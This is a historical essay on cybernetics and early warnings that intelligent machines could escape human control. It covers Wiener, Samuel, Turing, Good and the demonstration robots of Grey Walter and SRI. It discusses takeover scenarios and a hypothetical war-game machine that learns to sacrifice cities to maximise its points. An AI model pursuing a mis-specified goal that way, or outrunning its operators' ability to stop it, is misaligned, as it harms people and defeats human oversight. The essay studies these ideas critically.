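# Intelligent robots as a threat to human survival: the warnings of cybernetics researchers and why they were met with scepticism

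## Cybernetics, robots and the claims in dispute

Since the late 1940s, researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, have warned the public that intelligent machines could escape human control and endanger humanity. Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and many journalists did not believe them, partly because the machines on show bumped into things, fell over or ran the wrong way.

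Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave cybernetics its name. He warned that machines able to learn could act in ways their makers would understand too late to stop. Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, argued in the 1990s that machines would become more intelligent than people and take over from them. He showed small robots from his department in public, and critics judged his forecast partly by how those robots behaved. When did people have good reason to disbelieve these two men, and what was it? Later events alone cannot answer this, because a listener's reasons for doubting a warning in 1950 or 1997 could have been good or bad whether or not the warning turns out to be right.

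### Feedback, and why machines overshoot

The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, which means using information about the result of an action to correct the next action. A person reaching for a glass of water sees and feels how far the hand still is from the glass and moves to shrink the gap, without working out beforehand how far each muscle must contract. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, described this as control by the "margin of error" between an object and its goal, and called it negative feedback because the signal works against the error. They argued that a machine steered by such feedback, such as a target-seeking torpedo, has a purpose in the same sense as an animal.

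The same mechanism can fail when the corrections are too large. Suppose the hand is 40 centimetres short of the glass. If each correction covers half the remaining gap, the gap falls to 20 centimetres, then 10, then 5. If each correction is two and a half times the gap, the hand moves 100 centimetres and ends up 60 centimetres past the glass, and the next correction leaves it 90 centimetres short. In general, if each correction is k times the error, every step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error shrinks towards zero only when k is between 0 and 2.

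Rosenblueth and colleagues described a light-seeking machine that, because of this fault, swings wider at each turn until it misses its target. They compared it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand shakes more and more as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. The comparison began as a prediction. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) recalled working with the engineer Julian Bigelow on wartime apparatus to predict the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot when trying to pick something up and go into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that doctors knew the condition well and called it purpose tremor. Too little feedback also impairs movement. A person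 who cannot feel where his arm is, and cannot make up for it by watching, cannot pick up a pencil.

The founders of cybernetics had already explained clumsiness as a fault in the control of movement. A spectator who sees a robot swerve past a doorway cannot tell from the swerve alone whether the robot has a sound plan but a badly adjusted motor, or no real plan at all.

Wiener and his colleagues chose the word cybernetics in 1947, from the Greek for steersman, because the steering engines of ships were among the earliest well-developed feedback mechanisms. The field also covered learning machines, which change their own behaviour in the light of past results. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a book he finished in 1963, Wiener said that a system learns if it adjusts how it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones so as to do better by some criterion.

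Such a machine need not be a robot, which is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. The target-seeking torpedo fits that definition, but a computer program that plays checkers does not. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought an engineer who built a robot resembling an animal could readily make it faster and stronger than the original, while its learning and memory would be "quite rudimentary". However, programs that learned checkers arrived within about sixteen years, long before any robot that moved as well as a cat.

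### How artificial intelligence parted from cybernetics

John McCarthy, then a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). The organisers hoped to learn how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The 1956 workshop produced no such advances, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes in *Symbols versus Cybernetics* that it did distinguish the new field from its neighbours. Not everyone there liked the label. Rival names included *cybernetics* and *automata studies*, according to *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*.

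Reviewing the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence* in the late 1980s, McCarthy wrote that one reason for inventing the term "artificial intelligence" was "to escape association with" cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback, meaning control through continuously varying quantities such as voltages, was misguided. He also wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. The two fields also differed in method. By McCarthy's account, the Dartmouth meeting gave the first public emphasis to programming computers as the way to machine intelligence, whereas Wiener and others had thought in terms of building machines.

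The Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, is an example of what the programmers had in mind. It treated a proof in logic as a path through a branching tree of possible steps and used rules of thumb to cut off branches that looked unpromising. Unlike a light-seeking machine of the 1943 kind, which does little except sense and move, the program had no moving parts and no surroundings to sense.

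McCarthy was recalling events from some thirty years earlier in which he had taken a side, so his account of his motives deserves a little caution. But it is consistent with the institutional history. *Conjoined Twins*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, quotes Newell's recollection that "the continuous-system folks ended up in electrical-engineering departments" while AI researchers went to computer science. AI also had its own funding, which McCarthy credited to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who ran a new computing office at the US defence research agency ARPA. McCarthy said that the general scientific establishment had hardly any part in the decision. Four of the eleven people who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in its first decade were AI researchers, and all four had attended the Dartmouth workshop.

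Cyberneticists and AI researchers both believed that machines could be intelligent, but they disagreed about what to build, and by the time Warwick spoke they had been training their students separately for a generation. According to Communications of the ACM, British cyberneticists were especially likely to call simple laboratory learning devices "brains". To someone who wrote theorem-proving programs, such a device may well have looked like a toy with a grand name. AI researchers had rejected the cyberneticists' methods before they heard the forecasts, so there is reason to examine closely what they said about the warnings, though this does not make them wrong.

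The split between AI and cybernetics did not last in the form McCarthy gave it. Research on neural networks, webs of simple connected units that adjust themselves to data, belonged to cybernetics before the field of AI existed. It lost ground to symbolic programs in the 1970s and 1980s, but it is now what most people mean by AI. According to *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, Wiener's intellectual agenda now dominates under McCarthy's name for the field.

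### Machine rule before computers

The fear is much older than either field. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler applied the theory of evolution to steam engines and watches. He wrote that people were creating their own successors by giving machines ever more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to machines what intellect had been to humans. Humanity would find itself the inferior race "in the course of ages". He thought the machines would probably treat people as well as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need people to feed and repair them. He nevertheless called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any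 of this from the letter, in which he also imagines two steam engines having offspring.

The word robot comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920 and published in English in 1923. The literary scholar Dennis Jerz (1999) explains in a web guide to the play that Čapek's brother Josef coined the word from the Czech *robota*, meaning drudgery or servitude. The play's robots are living creatures that a factory makes from a chemical substitute for protoplasm. They are highly intelligent, and for years they quietly do jobs such as typing letters and sweeping streets. Then a scientist secretly alters some of them to be more like people. By this time governments have trained robots as soldiers, and robots outnumber humans by at least a thousand to one. The robots organise, seize weapons, ships and railways, and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare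 because he works with his hands. Čapek later protested that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots".

The age of a story is no evidence about whether it will come true. A sceptic can still use this history to argue that people who warn about intelligent machines are repeating an old one, and perhaps some are. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, cited Butler's prediction and argued that the case for it had grown stronger since. He wrote that the machines of Butler's day had only power, while those of 1960 also had some degree of thinking and communication.

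### Four claims

Butler and Čapek plainly did not predict the same thing. The same looseness runs through later arguments about takeover, the loss by humans to machines of the power to decide their own future. Four claims tend to travel together:

- Machines can exceed human intelligence.
- Machines that did so would be dangerous.
- This will happen by a given date.
- The danger will come from robots, and not from other machines.

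A person can accept any one of these claims and doubt the rest. Butler, for example, expected machines to become superior, but he gave no date beyond "the course of ages" and did not have walking robots in mind. A clumsy robot is also much stronger evidence against some of the claims than against others.

The claim that machines can exceed human intelligence is about what is possible at some time, so one machine's failure in front of an audience is weak evidence against it. The first aeroplanes that crashed did not show that flight was impossible. The failure would be stronger evidence if intelligence depended on skilled movement, so that a machine unable to cross a room could not reason well either. That is a serious view, but it needs an argument, and the checkers programs are some evidence against it because they played well without skilled movement.

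The claim that superior machines would be dangerous is a separate one, about what such machines would do if they existed. The behaviour of a robot stuck against a wall does not test this claim, because that robot is not superior. The claim has weaknesses, however. Butler's superior machines were kind, and the intelligent robots in Čapek's play did no harm for years, revolting after people had altered and armed them. Machines may also be dangerous without being superior. Wiener held that a machine no more intelligent than its makers could still do great damage if it worked faster than they could follow, so proving that humans are superior would not have answered his warning.

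The claim about robots is more vulnerable to doubt. If the threat is machines that chase people, seize buildings or carry weapons, then robots' tendency to fall over is reassuring, but only while it lasts and only about threats of that kind. Wiener's examples in 1960 included a game-playing program, a machine trained on war games to launch weapons, and an automated bottle factory, none of which needed to walk.

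The clumsiness of present robots matters most to claims about dates. A forecast that robots will overpower humanity within a few decades is a claim about the speed of engineering, and the present state of robots is direct evidence of how far engineers still have to go. But a single public demonstration is a poor measure, because it shows only how a machine performed at one moment, perhaps hampered by stage lights or a low battery, while the forecast depends on the rate of improvement. To judge that rate, a viewer would need to see comparable machines several years apart. A speaker who presents a robot in support of a forecast also invites the audience to judge the forecast by it. If the robot fails, they may fairly disregard it as evidence, but they still have to answer any other arguments the speaker gave.

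## Norbert Wiener's warning and Arthur Samuel's refutation, 1948 to 1965

Wiener predicted in 1948 that machines able to control themselves would change society, but for some years he was fairly calm about the danger. In his 1952 paper "The Future of Automatic Machinery", he wrote that such machines were much simpler than human beings, had no independent will, and threatened people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Arthur Samuel, who had worked at IBM before moving to Stanford University, quoted those words with approval (Samuel, 1981), although by then he was a severe critic of nearly everything Wiener had gone on to say about the subject.

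By the end of the 1950s Wiener was more worried. Samuel had written a checkers (draughts) program for an IBM computer, and it had learned to beat him. In a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, which *Science* published in May 1960, Wiener said that such programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener rejected the whole attitude to machines that he attributed to the man in the street. It started from the opinion that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He thought people inferred from this that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, and so they laughed off Butler's prediction that machines would rule.

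Wiener accepted that people may in principle be able to understand everything their machines do eventually, but he warned that this may take longer than the machine's task, perhaps by years or generations. A programmer who automates a decision also loses sight of many of the stages by which the program reaches it. A machine can cause these problems by being faster than its maker, even if it is no cleverer.

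Learning makes the problem worse. In Wiener's account, the simplest game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom to move, and an opponent soon learns its habits. A better program reviews past games and adjusts the weights. A more advanced one could also decide how much of the past is still worth studying. Wiener saw no definite limit to how many such levels engineers could add, although he expected the brain to remain superior at some level for a long time.

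Wiener then applied the idea of feedback to the people in charge, since they too correct a machine by seeing what it has done. A working off switch is therefore not enough, because the operator also has to know when to use it, and with a fast machine "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but too little feedback from them to stand. In the 1990s, Warwick returned to the problem of switching machines off.

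Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He gave no figures, but some invented ones show how the loss builds up. Suppose the factory makes 50,000 bottles a month and sells 10,000. The unsold stock grows by 40,000 a month, and after six months the owner has 240,000 bottles that nobody has bought, or two years' worth of sales. In general,

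unsold stock = (monthly output − monthly sales) × months of delay.

If the owner notices after one month, he has only 40,000 bottles to get rid of. If he doubles the speed of the factory and still takes six months to notice, he has 540,000. In both cases the machine does only what he asked for, and the damage depends on how fast it works and how long he takes to notice.

The third part of the argument concerns goals. In the factory example, the owner wanted profit but asked for bottles. Wiener took the same point from stories about magic, such as W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. If people use a machine that they cannot interrupt in time, he wrote, they must be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

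Nuclear war worried Wiener most. He thought it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. War games have scoring rules. If a game awarded ten points for each enemy base destroyed and took away one point for each city lost, a strategy that destroyed 20 bases and lost 50 cities would score 150, while keeping the peace would score nothing. A program that learned to play this game well would learn to sacrifice the cities. Wiener called this outcome "a nominal victory on points" that sacrificed national survival.

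Finally, Wiener compared machines with slaves. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent enough to be useful but also subservient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome had in effect run the affairs of their less intelligent masters. He thought that as machines worked at higher levels, the rule of machines that Butler foresaw would come nearer.

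Wiener's comparison of intelligent machines to slaves is the weakest part of his argument. A slave's intelligence threatens his owner because the slave has wishes of his own. Wiener did not explain how a machine would come to have aims that conflict with its orders, and the bottle factory has no such aims. He showed that obedience can be dangerous when the order is wrong and the machine is fast, but it does not follow that an intelligent machine will stop obeying.

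In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener also advised keeping a person inside the feedback loop, because people usually get what they want by checking their progress and turning back if necessary. He said he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over. For the same reason, he wanted a human expert to criticise the output of translating machines, and he expected a medical machine that made diagnoses without a doctor to cause many deaths sooner or later. Some engineers hoped to rely on failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of exploding. Wiener thought these devices were useful against dangers the designer had recognised but of very little use against others.

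### How the checkers program learned

Wiener and Samuel both used the checkers program as evidence. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel explained that he chose checkers because its rules are simple, its goal is definite, and nobody knew a method that would guarantee a win or a draw. A computer could not play perfectly by examining every possible line of play, because that would involve about 10^40 choices of moves and take some 10^21 centuries at three choices every billionth of a second.

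The program therefore looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three and at most 20, and gave each position it reached a score. The score was a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is a measurement of the board, such as how many more pieces the computer has than its opponent, and each w is a weight that sets how much that measurement counts. The program then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the computer. Suppose that after move A the opponent can choose between positions worth +15 and −5, and after move B between +4 and +3. Move A is then worth −5 and move B is worth +3, so the program plays B.

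Samuel gave the program two ways to improve. One was to memorise positions from earlier games with their scores, each of which already reflected a search of, say, three moves ahead. If the program reached one of these positions at the end of a new three-move search, the result in effect covered six moves. Repeating the process extended this further without any extra calculation. Several early attempts failed because the program scored quick and slow wins alike. With two kings against one, almost every move still leads to a win eventually, so it wasted moves. Samuel fixed this by shrinking a score slightly towards zero for each move of distance, so that the program chose quick wins and slow defeats.

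The other way was to change the weights. Wiener explained in *God and Golem, Inc.* that the machine examines the games it has played and raises the weights associated with winning. The weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces might, for example, move from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2. A trick that used to work against the machine would then stop working. The program could also play both sides of a game, which Samuel found especially useful in the early stages of learning.

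The program learned to play better than Samuel after eight or ten hours of machine time. Samuel had supplied the rules and an incomplete list of things that might matter, without saying how much each mattered. He deliberately gave the program no standard openings. But he fixed one term himself, which counted having more pieces than the opponent as good. If he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning would only have made it better at giving its pieces away.

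I think both men could have drawn correct conclusions from this detail. Samuel could have said that the goal came entirely from the programmer, since the program never questioned it, and Wiener that a learning machine gets better at pursuing whatever goal it has, including a mistaken one.

According to *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in Fortune magazine, Samuel said his program beat him because it had a perfect memory, great accuracy and enormous speed. In a few seconds the program made a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. It used no knowledge that a person could not have had. Wiener pointed out that Samuel was no expert at checkers to begin with, and that he could beat the program again after some instruction and practice. Burck, writing a year later, reported that the program now beat Samuel consistently, perhaps because it had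 improved in the meantime.

Samuel's checkers program was much weaker than the public came to believe. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM's Research News called a former Connecticut champion and one of the nation's foremost players. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which quotes a history by Jonathan Schaeffer. The game was heading for a draw until Nealey gave up the last piece guarding his back row. He won a rematch by post, with one win and five draws, and in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship. These results hardly affect Wiener's argument, which depended only on a program being able to beat the person who wrote it.

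### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the main part of his reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Wiener had set out to reject that last opinion. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes Samuel's sentence with the words "Wiener, to the contrary" in the middle.

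Samuel also argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer laid down. In his view, a machine cannot do anything until someone has told it how to proceed. He concluded that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

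Much of Samuel's refutation is true, and readers who had picked up the idea of a machine with desires of its own needed the correction. Wiener had encouraged this idea with his talk of slaves and genies, and newspapers, according to Freethink, had treated him as a new and better-educated Samuel Butler. Samuel worked for a company that sold computers and had reason to dislike frightening stories about them, but that doesn't affect whether he was right.

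However, "put in" can mean two things. A person can write a ten-line program that lists the prime numbers without knowing the millionth number on the list. He put that number in, in the sense that it follows from his instructions, but not in the sense that he knew what it was. Wiener accepted in 1963 that a designer builds in all of a machine's intelligence "in one sense", but denied that he must foresee all of its habits. If Samuel had foreseen his program's habits, he should have had no difficulty in beating it.

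Samuel's argument also does not answer the point about delay. Even if the bottle factory's machinery has no will or magic, and its only intention is the owner's instruction to make as many bottles as possible, the owner still ends up with 240,000 of them. The war machine is an even clearer case. Losing 50 cities is what Samuel called a subsidiary intention, since it follows by rule from the programmer's instruction to score points. Tracing that intention back to the programmer does not stop the machine in time.

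A defender of Samuel could answer that delay is an ordinary engineering problem. The factory owner can count his stock every month, or tell the machine to stop when the warehouse holds 20,000 bottles. This is a good answer for bottles, and it suggests that Wiener's example was less frightening than he intended. It works because everyone knows that a factory can make too much, and because a first mistake would teach the owner to set a limit. The answer is much weaker for a machine that decides when to start a nuclear war, because nobody has experienced what the limit should prevent and nobody can learn from a first mistake.

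Wiener did not believe that machines would rebel. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964), a U.S. News & World Report interview given shortly before his death, he dismissed as science fiction the idea that thinking robots would take over the earth, unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike". He said machines would not declare war unless people created the conditions for them to do so. If people ended up less clever than their machines, he said, "that isn't our being assassinated by the machine. That will be suicide." He did not expect machines to learn more than people for a long time, if ever. So Samuel's remark that machines have no will contradicted a view that Wiener did not hold, at least by then.

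Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel 1962), he wrote that the field was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he explained his reasons at greater length to Burck. He expected programs that would rewrite their own rules, and programs that would let one machine design a more powerful one. But somebody would first have to show a machine how to do these things, and he said that instructing a machine to be intelligent seems to require a higher order of understanding than the machine will have. People would therefore stay in control.

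Samuel's own program fits this principle only in a way that offers little comfort. He knew how to make a program improve, and perhaps that counts as a higher order of understanding, but he did not understand checkers better than the program played it. His knowledge did not tell him which moves the program would make, and in a war one would want to know the moves.

According to Burck, Samuel allowed an exception for a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of people. Samuel considered this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody knew enough about how brain cells connect. The article added an estimate, attributed to others, that copying the brain would cost more than a quintillion dollars (10^18) even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That total is wrong, because the article's own figures of 10 billion cells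 and an average of 100 connections each give $500 million for the cells and $10 billion for the connections, about a hundred-millionth of the published estimate.

Later developments in AI have made this exception a problem for Samuel's argument. In 1959 Samuel had distinguished his own method from what he called the neural-net approach, in which a network starts with random connections and learns through reward and punishment. He left that approach aside because the networks of the day were far too small. Engineers have since built the neural networks that now dominate AI without having to copy the brain cell by cell or first work out how to do each thing the networks learned to do.

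Samuel closed with a choice between magic and a mechanical human will, and some of his colleagues readily accepted the second. According to Burck, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer, since genes supply the first program and experience does the rest of the programming. On that view, a machine that follows instructions might still act on its own account, because otherwise people could not do so either.

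David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler meanwhile warned in *Science* that military computers might react so fast that the officers nominally in charge would have no time to judge. Burck thought their case one-sided but admitted they had a point. He replied that the military was already studying the problem, and that a business that handed its judgement to machines would lose out to smarter competitors. The reply about business is sensible where bad decisions cost money and rivals can profit from them, but it is less reassuring about armies, because an enemy's speed gives them a reason to decide faster.

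### What Wiener said about chess

Sceptics had better grounds to criticise Wiener's facts. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Two years later Wiener told a philosophy institute at New York University that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the moves textbooks recommend, "up to some point in the middle game".

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He used Wiener's remark as an example of how a myth grows. In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had described a chess program that was "not yet fully debugged" but good in the opening, and Dreyfus thought that Wiener had relied on this description. In its few recorded games the program played poor but legal chess, and in October 1960 a ten-year-old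 novice beat it in 35 moves. An earlier program from Los Alamos had played only on a reduced board of six squares by six. Dreyfus considered the larger board almost the only progress in nine years of work, since the play was still bad.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, defended Wiener without much warmth in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that Dreyfus had left out the next sentence, in which Wiener wrote that when these machines go wrong they "will go very wrong and commit absurdities". Wiener had been contrasting weak chess programs with strong checkers programs. But Papert thought the incident had no importance, "since Wiener is not a leader in programmed Artificial Intelligence". He also noted with some pleasure that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while his paper was in press.

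Papert was right about the missing sentence, which makes Wiener's claim much milder. The claim is still inaccurate, because a program that loses to a novice in 35 moves is not keeping up with masters into the middle game. In the context that Papert supplied, Wiener exaggerated even more, saying that checkers programs already played better than a checkers master until the end game. In 1966 Samuel's program lost all eight of its games against the world's two best players.

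Wiener was more careful in print. In 1960 he wrote that chess programs played a fair amateur game and that some of his friends expected them to reach master level in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make a prediction himself. By 1963 he was calling the programs "comparatively poor things". He was less cautious about hardware, saying in the interview with U.S. News & World Report that he had a hunch engineers would build computer memories from substances allied to genes within a decade or so, which did not happen.

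A listener in 1960 therefore had reason to distrust Wiener's claims about what machines could already do and what they would soon do. But his main argument depended very little on chess. It required a machine, such as an automatic factory, that works faster than its operator can follow and has a badly chosen goal.

### Turing and Good

The British mathematician Alan Turing reached a similar conclusion by another route. In a lecture in Manchester in 1951, he argued that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip human powers. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In a radio talk the same year, he said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, humanity should feel greatly humbled.

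Turing's warning assumed that machines would become more intelligent than people. Wiener's did not, so it could apply to machines that already existed. Someone who was sure in 1951 that no machine would ever match the human mind could therefore reject Turing's warning on that ground, but not Wiener's. Turing did not discuss badly chosen goals, which were Wiener's main concern, and said little about how machines would take over.

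I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. A bibliography reproduced by Ptak (2011) lists an earlier paper of his, from May 1963, about how to build such a machine economically. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

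The argument depends on how hard each improvement is compared with the one before. Suppose the first machine improves on its makers by 10 units on some scale, and each later gain is half as large as the last. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which never add up to more than 20. If each gain is at least as large as the last, the total has no limit. I. J. Good thought an explosion was certain once the first machine existed, but his definition alone does not show which case is true.

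Samuel had in effect already replied to Good in 1964, when he said that machines would design more powerful machines only after people had shown them how, and that people would therefore stay on top. But Good's argument required people to build only one machine that designed machines better than they did. The next design would then no longer depend on their understanding.

Good's conclusion was also quite unlike Wiener's. He began his article by saying that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he mentioned the need to control it only in a brief proviso. Wiener thought control was the main problem, and that it had already arisen with much simpler machines.

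### Samuel's second look

In 1981, seventeen years after Wiener's death, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh asked Samuel to comment on Wiener's 1952 paper. Samuel praised the paper as level-headed but wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it a pity that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified", and wrote that people who followed Wiener were doing harm by "flaying the computer for man's failings".

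By 1981 computers had done a great deal of good, and no machine had started a war. This is weak evidence against Wiener, because he had set no date and his worst case required a government to let a learning machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. If no government had done so, the years without a disaster are little evidence of what would happen if one did. The remark about human failings was not really an objection either, since Wiener's factory owner and war planners both come to harm through their own failings. The two men disagreed about whether a fast machine makes such failings much more dangerous.

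In other respects Samuel now thought Wiener had underestimated computers. Wiener had believed they would always be far inferior to the brain because their parts took up so much space, but by then engineers could expect to fit a million circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square. Computers also handled information much better than Wiener had expected. But the automatic factory was late because, Samuel wrote, Wiener, like most people in the early 1950s, had not appreciated how hard it would be to connect a computer to the physical world. Even the most menial factory job depends on vision, and engineers were only then learning to give machines anything like it.

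## Robots on public show, 1948 to 1988

While Wiener and Samuel argued about checkers-playing programs, the public was looking at machines that moved. In Britain these were the electric "tortoises" built by William Grey Walter, a physiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol. In the United States the best known was Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. The tortoises and Shakey were clumsy, but journalists made them sound much more capable than they were.

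### Grey Walter's tortoises

Walter built the first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949, according to the University of the West of England's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*. Nobody could build a model of the brain with ten thousand million parts, so he used the tortoises to test whether complicated behaviour might depend less on the number of parts than on the connections between them.

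Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* sets out Walter's reasoning. Two elements, A and B, can be related in seven ways: neither is active, only A is, only B is, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other. The number rises very fast with more elements. A thousand elements have about a million possible one-way links, and if each link can be present or absent, there are about 2^1,000,000 possible wirings. That is roughly 10^300,000, the figure Walter gave, though he allowed that many millions of them might be useless.

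Each tortoise had three wheels and a loose shell. The front wheel did all the driving and steering, and a steering motor could turn it continuously, but in only one direction. A photoelectric cell sat on the same vertical shaft, so it always pointed the same way as the wheel. The shell hung on a rubber mount, and a switch closed if the shell hit something or tilted on a slope.

The tortoise's "brain" was two valves (vacuum tubes), which amplified the signal from the photocell one after the other. Each valve controlled a relay, an electrical switch that changed the speed of the motors. A moderate light affected only the second relay, because its signal needed both stages of amplification. A very bright light could work the first relay as well. When the shell switch closed, it connected the output of the second valve back to the input of the first, and the pair stopped amplifying and began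 to oscillate about once a second. This gave four patterns of behaviour:

| Conditions | Driving motor | Steering motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strong light | Half speed | Full speed | Moves forward in loops, scanning the room |
| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | Runs towards the light |
| Very bright light | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away |
| Contact or steep slope | Changes back and forth | Changes back and forth | Butts, turns and recoils until clear, whatever the light |

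A lamp's brightness falls with the square of the distance, so a lamp a tortoise could just detect at four feet was four times as bright at two feet and sixteen times as bright at one. The tortoise therefore ran towards a lamp, turned away when it got close, and wandered around it.

The tortoise's steering stopped when its photocell picked up a light, but the photocell was rarely pointing straight ahead at that moment, so the tortoise ran off at an angle until it lost the light. The steering then had to turn through nearly a full circle to find it again. Each repetition left the tortoise better aimed, but Walter admitted in his notes that the process "often looks clumsy". A spectator could easily have mistaken the swerves for failures.

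Other failures were real. As the batteries ran down, the valves amplified less, so a lamp that had repelled a freshly charged tortoise no longer did. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger in a hutch so that a tortoise with low batteries would go in, recharge and come out again. Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked, and the lamp eventually set the hutch on fire. Walter conceded that most of the machines, left to themselves, would run out of power before reaching the hutch.

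In December 1949 the Daily Express gave accurate technical details of Walter's robot tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, but another paper reported that toys able to think, climb stairs and dance a jig might be in Christmas stockings in 1950. Time called the tortoises the oddest pets in pet-loving Britain. The BBC made a newsreel about them in early 1950. Holland later examined the film closely and found that one tortoise's obstacle avoidance was not working, that part of the film runs at double speed, and that somebody had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering so that she would run straight home to her hutch. The film therefore made the tortoises look faster and more reliable than they were.

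Walter also encouraged generous interpretations. A small lamp on each tortoise came on whenever the steering motor ran. In front of a mirror, the photocell detected the lamp's reflection and stopped the motor, which turned the lamp off. With the reflection gone, the motor started again and the cycle repeated. Walter wrote that if an animal had flickered and jigged like this, a biologist could justifiably have credited it with recognising itself. But the photograph that seems to show this behaviour does not show it, because the tortoise was carrying a candle much brighter than its lamp.

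In 1951 Walter's technician, W. J. Warren, built six sturdier tortoises, and three of them appeared at the Festival of Britain, a national exhibition. IEEE Spectrum reports that Elmer and Elsie performed there daily, but the University of the West of England is probably right that the performers were the newer machines, since the old pair needed frequent attention and disappeared that year. The tortoises were a great success. Alan Turing saw them in August with friends from Cambridge, and the party was "particularly amused", according to Nahum in *Tortoises and Turing*. Turing gave his own warning about machines the same year, so a person could evidently laugh at the tortoises and still take the forecast seriously.

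The tortoises were very poor evidence for or against a robot takeover. They could not learn, and Walter had built them to study nerves. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, their simple responses resembled bacterial "intelligence". Their success showed that a few parts could produce surprisingly varied behaviour, but it fell far short of showing that many parts would produce a mind.

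### Shakey and Life magazine

Shakey was more ambitious, because it was supposed to plan its actions before carrying them out. SRI's original proposal, reproduced on the robot-history page *1967*, described a programme to develop "intelligent automata for automatic reconnaissance". The long-range aim was to develop machines that could gather and transmit information in a hostile environment between 1970 and 1980.

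Shakey carried a television camera, an optical range finder and feelers that detected contact. Its computer stood in another room. A program divided the camera's picture into light and dark areas and recorded an edge wherever two areas met along a sharp enough line. From a few edges it could usually infer which of a small number of objects was in view, without seeing the far side. SRI made this easier by putting Shakey in plain rooms with dark baseboards and large, simple blocks.

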